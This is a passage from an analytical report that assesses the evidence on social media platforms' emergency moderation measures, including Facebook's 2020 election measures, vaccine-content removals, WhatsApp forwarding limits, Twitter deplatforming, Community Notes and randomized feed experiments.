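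The weeks after the vote are just as hard to interpret. Views of large misinformation cascades had fallen from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after the election, while many of the emergency measures were in effect. Either the measures didn't fit the new false claims or Facebook couldn't enforce them fast enough. Views fell again in late November, but by mid-December the number of large misinformation cascades had risen about tenfold.

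Facebook ended many of its measures between 30 November and 10 December, so the timing fits. González-Bailón and colleagues add that December isn't normally a busy month for political misinformation. But that December was unusual because Trump's supporters were still disputing the result and the first COVID-19 vaccines were arriving. Twitter is a rough comparison, and misinformation there stayed relatively high from the election until the Capitol riot, according to a study discussed below, without the deep dip Facebook had in late November. This makes it more likely that Facebook's own actions caused the dip, although Twitter was also moderating election claims.

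January is a poor test of the measures. The study counts the whole month as a period of stronger measures, but by the committee's dates, none of the earlier measures returned before the 6th. Posts from late January also had little time to collect reshares before the data ended.

The measures probably did reduce misinformation, but nobody can tell from these data by how much, or which of the dozens of measures mattered.

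### A rule that missed most of the posts

One of Facebook's permanent rules penalized Pages and groups for repeated misinformation, but ordinary users faced no comparable penalty, and the emergency measures only partly covered this gap. A Page (the kind of account that celebrities, companies and news outlets use) lost visibility if fact-checkers rated two of its posts false within 90 days. For a group the limit was three. Ordinary users started 89% of the large misinformation cascades. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted only posts from Pages, groups and websites with at least two false ratings, they captured about 16,000 of the 114,000 cascades.

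Facebook had a good reason to concentrate on Pages. The average Page had about 18,000 followers, while the average user had about 500 friends. Among large misinformation cascades, 10.6% of those started by Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those started by users. But users started so many more large cascades that they probably account for at least twice as many of those that reached 100,000 views, about 2,700 compared with at most 1,300 for Pages.

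A rule for users would have needed to affect only a few people, because roughly 1% of users made most of the misinformation reshares. Facebook extended its repeat-offender rule to individual users in May 2021. González-Bailón and colleagues point out that this created a natural test. If the old rule had pushed misinformation into chains of ordinary users, those chains should have become less important after the change.

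### Removing vaccine misinformation

In late 2020 Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that kept posting them, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine Pages, and 92 anti-vaccine and eight pro-vaccine groups. They used a comparative interrupted time series, fitting a trend to the year before the policy, projecting it forward to February 2022, and comparing the projection with what happened. The pro-vaccine Pages and groups showed whether vaccine content in general had changed.

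Anti-vaccine Pages published only 49% as many posts as projected, and anti-vaccine groups only 32% as many. But total engagement in the groups, counting likes, comments, shares and other reactions, was 33% higher than projected, so the average post received about four times as much engagement as the old trend implied. For the Pages, engagement fell by an estimated 27%, but the margin of error runs from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, which is too wide to show whether engagement dropped.

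Facebook also removed useful material. Twelve of the 49 Pages and three of the 31 groups it removed were pro-vaccine. Those three groups were more than a third of the pro-vaccine groups in the sample. Pro-vaccine Pages published 28% fewer posts than projected, though removals may not explain the whole shortfall.

Broniatowski and colleagues describe several ways in which people got around the removals:

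- Anti-vaccine Pages linked to one another, so someone who lost one Page could find the next. Such links became much rarer after the policy, but enough survived to keep the network connected.
- Groups and Pages posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so a copy remained if Facebook deleted one. This also became less common, but new groups joined in and reconnected parts of the network that the removals had separated.
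- Posts increasingly linked to video sites and social networks with looser rules, such as BitChute, Rumble and Gab. The rate was about three times as high as before. Facebook can remove a link to such a site, but it can't remove the video.

They also suspect that users adapted to a change in the ranking. In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and angry reactions to anti-vaccine posts then fell to about half the projected level while other reactions rose. This is weaker evidence of evasion, because a change in what people were posting about could have had the same effect.

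Claims of severe side effects made up a larger share of the posts that remained on anti-vaccine Pages. Lorien Abroms, the study's senior author, called the unchanged engagement "incredibly concerning," according to CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*.

The study's weakest point is its timing. The projections come from a year when nobody could get a COVID-19 vaccine, and the policy began just as the first ones became available, so interest in side effects was bound to grow. Engagement might have doubled or tripled without the removals, in which case holding it roughly level would count as a success. The pro-vaccine accounts are an imperfect guide to how much it would have grown, since people worried about side effects are more likely to visit groups that discuss them. With only eight pro-vaccine groups for comparison, the researchers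 couldn't establish that engagement had risen more in the anti-vaccine groups. The study does show that counting deleted posts is a poor way to judge a removal policy.

### When reviewers went home

In March 2020 Facebook and YouTube sent most of their human reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. The quarterly moderation counts that both companies publish show what happened afterward. The figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*.

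| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals against removal | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: actions on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: actions on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: actions on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |

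YouTube's removals doubled because the company chose to let software remove more videos, even if some were removed by mistake. The alternative, it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), was to remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those categories more than tripled. To limit the damage, YouTube generally didn't issue strikes (formal penalties that can cost a creator the channel) for videos that no person had reviewed.

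YouTube reinstated half of the videos whose owners appealed, up from a quarter. The error rate across all removals was probably lower, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. The reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed, but that surely underestimates the errors, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and waiving the strikes gave creators less reason to file one. The true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 50%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the policy was a good trade-off.

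Facebook's results varied by subject. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) explained that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-harm, so it acted on fewer of them while reviewers were absent. On Instagram the number fell by almost 80%, but it was back at 1.3 million by the third quarter, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. This recovery as reviewers came back makes it much more likely that their absence caused the fall.

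The same argument doesn't work as well for Facebook's main platform. Its actions on suicide and self-harm content fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, even though reviewers were at work for most of that quarter, so the number evidently varies widely for reasons other than their absence. The rise in hate speech actions can't be attributed to the emergency alone either, because Facebook was extending its detection software to more languages at the time.

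Facebook often couldn't offer appeals, so it lost a useful check on its mistakes. It found some mistakes without appeals and restored 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules, equal to about 6% of the posts it acted on under those rules during the quarter.

Like the removal counts after Southport, these figures don't measure how much harmful material people saw, and Facebook said it had been unable to calculate this for violent or sexual posts. The companies also compile the numbers themselves and sometimes change them. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later revisions to the 2020 figures, including those for suicide and self-harm. Still, the Instagram figures are a warning that an emergency can take away a company's reviewers and that software doesn't replace them equally well on every subject.

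### WhatsApp's forwarding limit

WhatsApp can't read users' encrypted messages to find and remove false ones, so on 7 April 2020 it limited forwarding instead. Users could then forward a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time, down from five (MIT Technology Review, *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, 2020). Within about two weeks, WhatsApp announced that the number of these highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

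A large fall is easy to believe because the limit directly restricts forwarding, which is what WhatsApp measured. If everyone had been forwarding to five chats and switched to one, forwards would have dropped by 80% even if nobody had changed their mind about what was worth sending. An earlier limit of five chats had cut forwarding by 25%, according to Gadgets 360.

The 70% figure comes from WhatsApp alone, with no comparison group. DW's *WhatsApp restricts spread of misinformation* (2020) reported that forwarding had jumped at the start of the pandemic, so the baseline was unusually high and some of that surge might have faded anyway. Users could also copy a message's text and paste it into as many chats as they liked. A pasted message looks like a new one, so WhatsApp didn't count it as a forward, and some users may have switched from forwarding to pasting.

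WhatsApp also didn't say how many of the missing messages were rumours and how many were correct advice. The limit might still have helped if correct advice is easier to find elsewhere than a particular rumour, but WhatsApp's figure can't show whether it did.

### Twitter's account removals after the Capitol riot

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, in the days after the riot of 6 January 2021. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), by McCabe and colleagues, measured the effect on misinformation using a panel of more than 500,000 users matched to American voter records. The study defined misinformation as links to websites known for publishing it.

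David Lazer, who led the study, told Northeastern University that sharing of such links fell by about half. The removed accounts' followers also shared less misinformation. UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024) explains that they had shared more than the panel's average before the removals and shared less than the average afterwards. Followers could no longer retweet the missing accounts. Some users who had regularly posted false claims also left Twitter by choice.

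The riot happened in the same week as the deplatforming. It may have embarrassed some people into silence, and the election dispute was nearly over. McCabe and colleagues said this timing kept them from reliably determining the size of the effect, according to *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). In the same article, Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, called the McCabe paper methodologically strong but warned that users might have taken their misinformation to Telegram or Gab.

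A later study, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), disputes that the benefit lasted. The researchers analysed more than 400 million tweets from early 2020 to late 2022 and divided the accounts that discussed COVID-19 vaccines into 25 communities. The community that had included Trump's account went quiet after the removals. But from March 2021 other right-wing communities produced a much larger share of the tweets than earlier trends predicted, and people retweeted them more. The combined share of vaccine tweets from vaccine-sceptical communities rose from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022, even though Twitter was removing posts and accounts under its vaccine rules for most of that time. Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the account removals appear to have been counterproductive.

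That goes further than their evidence allows. A community's share of the tweets can grow because its members post more or because everyone else loses interest, and by 2022 many vaccinated people had little left to say about vaccines. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that an outside event could explain the results only if it was long-lasting and mainly affected the sceptics, which they consider implausible. But the introduction of vaccine mandates seems to fit that description quite well. They do show that removing the best-known accounts didn't stop the same kind of material from reaching a large audience on Twitter.

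*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared 1,778 Twitter accounts with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly beforehand, which partly controls for other news at the time. Right after the removals, the Twitter users began sharing news from more extreme outlets, but over the following year they drifted back towards the centre. Neither change appeared on Reddit. Conservative users were less likely than others to remain active on Twitter, which may account for part of the drift.

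Emergencies often last days or weeks, so the short-term result matters most. The studies mostly agree that removing the most prolific accounts soon reduced what those accounts and their followers spread, though it also angered some of the people who stayed.

### Does misinformation spread faster?

González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation on Facebook spread more slowly than other posts, which conflicts with the best-known result in the field. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 and found that false stories travelled farther and deeper than true ones. The survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that the false stories also reached the same number of people six times as fast. Researchers still cite the Twitter result as the standard finding, for example in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking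 on Social Media* (2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with stories that fact-checkers had confirmed. Facebook's fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 large cascades as true, so González-Bailón and colleagues compared misinformation with everything else, including celebrity news and other posts from Pages with huge followings. The average misinformation cascade had 682 reshares, against 919 for all posts. Misinformation cascades were larger after the researchers adjusted for subject and for whether a user, Page or group started the cascade.

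Facebook was also trying to slow misinformation by demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and the study used those same ratings to decide what counted as misinformation. The demotion could therefore explain the slow spread. Twitter did less of this during most of the years that Vosoughi and colleagues studied. It also let accounts have any number of followers, while Facebook capped a user's friends at 5,000.

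Results also depend on which posts a study includes. Vosoughi and colleagues began with tweets that had drawn replies linking to a fact-check, and professional fact-checkers have little reason to examine a false story that nobody shares. Studies based on Twitter's volunteer fact-checkers found the opposite result. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), misleading posts received about 37% fewer retweets than posts the volunteers judged accurate. This may be partly because volunteers tend to check posts from influential accounts, but *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same gap after adjusting for the author's influence. Li and Gao, who sorted posts by the websites they linked to, also found that low-credibility posts didn't necessarily get more engagement overall.

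Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original author, so researchers have to guess who passed a post to whom. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt more than 28,000 of Vosoughi and colleagues' cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of about 100 people or more, different methods agreed on fewer than a fifth of the links. That casts doubt on claims about how deep or broad Twitter cascades are. It doesn't affect the speed result in the same way, because the number and timing of retweets stay the same whichever links researchers infer.

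Even the finding about depth may be explained by cascade size. According to *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades of equal size on Twitter and concluded that they spread in similar ways, the main difference being that false news was more infectious. On Facebook, though, misinformation cascades were deeper than others of the same size.

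So whether falsehoods travel faster depends on the platform, its rules and the comparison. This affects the choice between two measures in Facebook's memo on at-risk countries: limiting the speed of reshares and demoting posts after the second reshare. If misinformation moves slowly through long chains of users, as it did on Facebook in 2020, a speed limit would mostly catch other posts, and demotion would suit the problem better. The speed limit might be the better choice on a platform where falsehoods spread faster.

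### Ranking the overrides

The best before-and-after evidence comes from X's Community Notes, a permanent feature. Notes appear at different times on different posts, so researchers can compare thousands of posts with and without them on the same day, which removes much of the influence of the news. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 237,677 posts and found that a note reduced further spread by 62%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also found a reduction, by matching each post with a blend of similar posts.

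However, a note can affect only the reposts that come after it. If a post would eventually get 10,000 reposts and already has 8,000 when the note appears, the note prevents 62% of the remaining 2,000, or about an eighth of the total. Chuai and colleagues warn that notes may come too late for the early stage, when a post spreads most. Large cascades on Facebook also grew most in their first 24 hours.

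There is much less evidence about boosting trusted news. Reporters who saw internal summaries wrote that Facebook's news-quality boost in November 2020 made mainstream outlets more visible. According to González-Bailón and colleagues, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) looked for the effect from outside the company and found very little. Both accounts could be right if the boost was small or brief.

The table puts the overrides in order of how good the evidence is that they reduced the spread of harmful material.

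| Override | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on misleading posts | Strong | They often arrive late |
| Removing prolific accounts | Fairly strong for the first weeks | The riot happened at the same time |
| Facebook's combined election measures | Moderate | The fall began months earlier, and the measures overlapped |
| Limiting forwards | Good for forwarding, weak for misinformation | Only the company has the data |
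| Boosting trusted news | Weak | Accounts of its effect conflict |
| Removing vaccine misinformation | Weak, with signs of little effect | Vaccines arrived at the same time |
| Letting software remove posts unreviewed | None | The companies counted removals, not views |

In the first hours of an emergency, a company might reasonably order these measures differently. Notes need volunteers who agree, and removing accounts requires judging who deserves removal. A forwarding limit needs neither, and WhatsApp's worked within weeks at most. It ranks low in the table because outsiders could measure so little, and a company could use its own data to find out whether it should rank higher.

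## Randomized experiments with changed feeds

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign each user at random to one of two feeds. Both groups live through the same news, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the feed.

These experiments measure exposure, belief and behaviour, and a feed can change one without changing the others. Exposure is what appears on people's screens. Belief covers what they think is true and their political attitudes. Behaviour is what they do on the platform, such as sharing a post, or off it, such as getting vaccinated or leaving home before a flood.

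### Vaccine posts ranked by trustworthiness

In early 2021, during the pandemic, Facebook tested an alternative to engagement ranking. For more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines, it ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of popularity. WHYY's *Facebook froze as anti-vaccine comments swarmed users*, an Associated Press story drawn from Haugen's documents, reports that these users saw nearly 12% less content that repeated debunked claims and 8% more from health authorities such as the World Health Organization. They also had 7% fewer negative interactions on the site.

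The 12% and 8% are modest changes in exposure. Someone who would have seen 25 debunked posts would have seen 22. The 7% measures behaviour on Facebook. The results don't cover what people believed or whether anyone got vaccinated. The story gives no margins of error. It also doesn't explain how Facebook chose the users, so treating the test as randomized assumes that the company followed normal practice.

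Facebook's staff were enthusiastic, and one asked, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" The company acted on many of the findings about a month later and shelved some of the suggestions. It said it had needed time to consider and implement the changes, while critics such as Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, blamed its dependence on engagement. At the time, 10% of Americans had received a first vaccine dose and a third were thinking of refusing one. A month's delay does harm in a pandemic and would make the result useless in a flood, so a company has to test such a ranking before an emergency.

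Another proposal was never tested. Company research in February had found that as many as 60% of comments on vaccine posts were hostile to vaccines or reluctant about them. In early March an employee supported switching off all comments under vaccine posts until Facebook's software could recognize the harmful ones. Facebook didn't do it, and Zuckerberg announced labels for vaccine posts instead. The WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, turned down free advertising from Facebook because they were worried about the comments. Such comments were so common under health authorities' posts that a trial combining the new ranking with closed comments would have been worth running.

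### A chronological feed in the 2020 election

Haugen told Congress that ranking posts by source quality, or by time, would serve users better than ranking by engagement. A chronological feed is also an obvious emergency override, because a company can switch it on without judging any post. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm.

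On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 69% higher in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Users of the chronological feed also saw more political content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends.

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platform than people with the algorithmic feed. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the chronological group spent 37% more time each day than typical American users, while the algorithmic group spent 73% more. If the number of posts people see is proportional to their time, the chronological group still saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total (1.69 × 0.79 = 1.34).

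Belief didn't follow exposure. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group hadn't received the usual algorithm, because Facebook introduced its 63 emergency measures during the trial. They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of articles from more than a thousand news outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They concluded that the temporary measures might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%, and that readers might wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

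Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that their results might have differed with another ranking system, but they hadn't reported the emergency measures. The randomization is sound, since both feeds ran during the same weeks. The disagreement is about whether the result also applies to the feed Facebook runs without emergency measures.

The 40.9% compares the algorithmic feed with the chronological feed, while the 24% compares Facebook's feed with itself at other times. Because the baselines differ, subtracting 24 from 40.9 does not show that the ordinary algorithm would have beaten the chronological feed by about 17%.

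For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59.1 among the same total number of posts. If emergency measures had lowered that number by 24% throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8, or 22% fewer than the chronological feed. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured overlapped with only 51 of the trial's 91 days, so the average reduction over the whole trial was about 13.5%, and the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59.1 ÷ 0.865 = 68.3.

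| Assumption | Untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed (chronological = 100) | Advantage of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| As measured, with emergency measures | 59 | 41% |
| Measures cut untrustworthy posts by 24% for 51 of 91 days | 68 | 32% |
| Measures cut untrustworthy posts by 24% for all 91 days | 78 | 22% |

Even these corrections are rough, because they treat the chronological feed as unaffected by the measures, when deleting a group or a post removes it from every feed. The two teams also counted different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with at least two strikes for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy. Bagchi and colleagues note this difference and the mismatched dates, and add that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

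The timing raises a further doubt. According to the January 6th Committee's staff, Facebook switched off its news-quality boost on 10 December and didn't restore it until 13 January. Bagchi and colleagues' period of lower exposure spans that gap, so something besides the boost may have contributed.

Bagchi and colleagues are right that the 40.9% doesn't describe Facebook's ordinary feed. But the emergency measures could explain the algorithm's whole advantage only if they cut untrustworthy content by about 73% during those 51 days, three times the estimated fall. The ordinary algorithm was probably still better than a chronological feed on this one measure, though by a smaller margin.

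The dispute matters less for the finding about belief. If the emergency measures cleaned the algorithmic feed more than the chronological one, they widened the difference between the two groups, which should have made an effect on attitudes easier to detect.

### Removing reshares and switching the algorithm on

A companion experiment with about 23,000 users tested a stronger version of the reshare controls in Facebook's memo on at-risk countries, removing every reshared post from some users' feeds for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People without reshares saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. They also knew less about the news, which is a serious drawback in an emergency, when people rely on friends to pass on information such as a road closure.

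All of these trials took something away from people who had been using Facebook's algorithm for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They didn't need X's permission because users could choose between the two feeds in the app.

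Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't measurably change any of these attitudes.

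Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it preserves some of the algorithm's earlier influence. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who, unlike most users of the platform, had chosen a chronological feed, so they may not be typical. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the null results from Facebook as proof that ranking never affects belief. It also suggests a limit on emergency overrides, because users will still be following the accounts they added over the preceding months if the algorithm is switched off on the night of an attack.

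A more selective change to X's feed did affect users' feelings. The Decoder reported on an experiment with 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign, in which researchers used a technical workaround to filter posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt less negative about their political opponents. This is encouraging for demoting such posts during unrest, but the researchers measured feelings about a political party and did not test whether participants became less likely to threaten a neighbour.

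### Removing repeat offenders

The most direct test of removing misinformation from feeds appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2026. Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues used Meta's data to find sources that fact-checkers had caught posting falsehoods at least twice. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies how misinformation spreads, reviewed the work in a commentary republished by the University of Technology Sydney.

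These sources made up 1.1% of the content the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users accounted for nearly 80% of the views of that content. For the most exposed 2.5%, repeat offenders supplied about 60% of the political and social content that came from Pages and groups.

Nearly 16,000 people agreed to take part in the experiment. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed the repeat offenders' posts from the feeds of half of them, which reduced their exposure to these sources by about 70%. For each platform, the researchers compared the two groups on ten outcomes, including whether people believed false claims, how well they could tell true claims from false, how polarized they were and how much they trusted the media. They found no measurable difference in any of the ten. The same was true among people who had seen the most from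 these sources, although the estimates for them were less precise.

Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, told the University of Warsaw that people who encounter this material already hold strong views and may seek it out to reinforce them. That would explain the result, but so would the small size of the change. The experiment removed 70% of this material, which was only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and left about one. A person could also hear the same claims from friends or on television. An override that reduced a rumour across a whole city would also change what those friends said, an effect that an experiment on scattered individuals can't reproduce.

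Rizoiu also objects that Facebook's emergency measures had already reduced the untrustworthy content in the control group's feed. This matters, but less than the small dose. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy content fell by 24%. If the ordinary amount is 100, the control group saw 76, and a 70% cut left the other group with about 23. The experiment compared 76 with 23 instead of 100 with 23, so it tested roughly two thirds of the full difference. In the weeks before the measures took effect, it tested the full difference. A bigger concern is that the measures may have removed the most inflammatory posts first, leaving posts that were less likely to change anyone's mind.

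A finding of "no measurable change" also doesn't rule out a small average change, or a large change in a few people. With about 8,000 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect an average shift of about 0.04 standard deviations. If 1% of people had shifted by a full standard deviation and everyone else had stayed the same, the average would have shifted by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the researchers would probably have missed it. They would almost certainly have detected a shift as large as the one Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

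Other trials from the same election project had similar results. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarization. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed Americans through the election and the pandemic without randomizing them, and likewise found that heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

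The repeat-offender rule is useful as an override because Facebook can draw up the list before an emergency, so nobody has to judge new claims while they are spreading. The experiment is strong evidence that the rule reduces exposure to the listed sources. But the rule does nothing about an account that invents its first rumour during the emergency. It also depends on fact-checkers, and the researchers say the measure they tested "is no longer possible" in the United States because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in 2025.

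### Misleading posts that nobody flagged

A list of repeat offenders would also have missed most of the Facebook content that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, according to Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They studied the first three months of 2021 and reasoned that a post does harm only if people see it and it changes what they do:

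impact per user = sum over links of [ views × effect of one view ] ÷ number of users

To estimate the effect of seeing a headline once, researchers ran survey experiments in which 18,725 people read headlines from vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. The researchers then used a model based on those answers to predict the effect of 13,206 links on Facebook's 233 million American users.

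CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that links flagged by fact-checkers received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. In the surveys, false claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying 8.7 million by 1.5 and dividing by 233 million gives about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times the published estimate for flagged links.

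Flagged links did more harm per view, but unflagged links reached far more people. One *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that officials were investigating. It received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Nothing in it was false, but readers couldn't tell from it how rare such deaths were or whether the vaccine was responsible.

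Removing every flagged link would therefore have prevented only about 2% of the estimated harm. A system that ranks posts by the trustworthiness of their source might well have moved the *Tribune* story up, because the *Tribune* is a reputable newspaper. A platform that wants to boost authoritative sources during a health emergency may need to treat health agencies and news outlets differently.

The 46-fold figure comes partly from a model, and nobody changed a feed to produce it. The figure depends on the assumptions that reading a headline on Facebook has the same effect as reading it in a survey, and that the effects of many headlines add up. It also measures intention to get vaccinated, which lies somewhere between belief and behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) estimates that as many as 3 million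 more Americans might have been vaccinated without the vaccine-sceptical content. Since 2.28% of 233 million is 5.3 million, this estimate presumably allows for people who intend to get a vaccine but never do.

These results can be reconciled with the null results from the election, because by autumn 2020 most Americans had held their political views for years, whereas the vaccines were new. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that X's algorithm changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty. Sudden emergencies are probably more like the vaccine case, because people have no settled opinions about new information such as which bridge is closed. No randomized trial has tested this during a flood or an attack.

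### Prompts and friction before sharing

An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether something is true before they share it. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then asked everyone which headlines about COVID-19 they would share. The prompt nearly tripled the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. A later replication with more than 1,500 people found a small effect. Both studies measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they share on their own phones.

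*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports a much larger experiment, which measured actual sharing among 33 million Facebook users. Some of them saw an advertisement reminding them to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder reduced the likelihood of sharing it again in the following hour by a relative 2.6%. A second trial, with 75,763 Twitter users who saw the reminders for more than a week, also found a reduction.

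The effect is small, but the reminder is inexpensive, works within an hour and requires no fact-checking. A platform could show it to a whole city a few minutes after an attack. Nobody has established whether it works as well on frightened people, or whether it also makes them hesitate to share a genuine warning.

Friction goes further than a reminder because it adds a step before the user can share. In 2021 TikTok began putting a warning on videos that fact-checkers had been unable to confirm and asking people who tried to share one whether they were sure. TikTok reported that sharing of these videos fell by 24% in its test. The accuracy advertisements had a much smaller effect, probably because TikTok's question appeared at the moment of sharing and concerned that particular video. But somebody first had to identify the video as unconfirmed. In the first hour after an attack, a platform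 could show the same question on every fast-spreading post about the event, though people might soon learn to tap through it.

Educating users in advance worked less well in one large field test. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes a trial that showed Twitter users a video intended to help them resist misinformation. Links to unreliable sites made up 0.47% of the links in their tweets, the same share as for users who hadn't seen the video.

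Some evidence supports adding good information to people's feeds. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a 2024 experiment with 3,395 WhatsApp and Instagram users in France and Germany. Following news accounts made people better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. This is a rare case in which changing what people saw also made their beliefs more accurate. One reason may be that most people see few false posts that could be removed, while many see so little news that adding some makes a large difference.

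### What matters within hours

In an emergency that lasts hours, behaviour matters most. People have to leave a street that is about to flood, keep clear of a road that ambulances need, or stay away from a mob. Beliefs matter if they affect those decisions, so the relevant ones are narrow, such as whether the water is still rising. Polarization and trust in the media, which the election trials measured, are unlikely to change overnight and would make little difference to an evacuation if they did.

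Averages are also a poor guide to the rarest and most dangerous behaviour. Suppose a false rumour leads one in 10,000 people who see it to join a riot. If half a million people in a city see it, about 50 will join, enough to start serious violence. In an experiment with 8,000 people in each group, researchers could expect about one rioter among those who saw the rumour, and comparing the groups' average attitudes would not detect that person.

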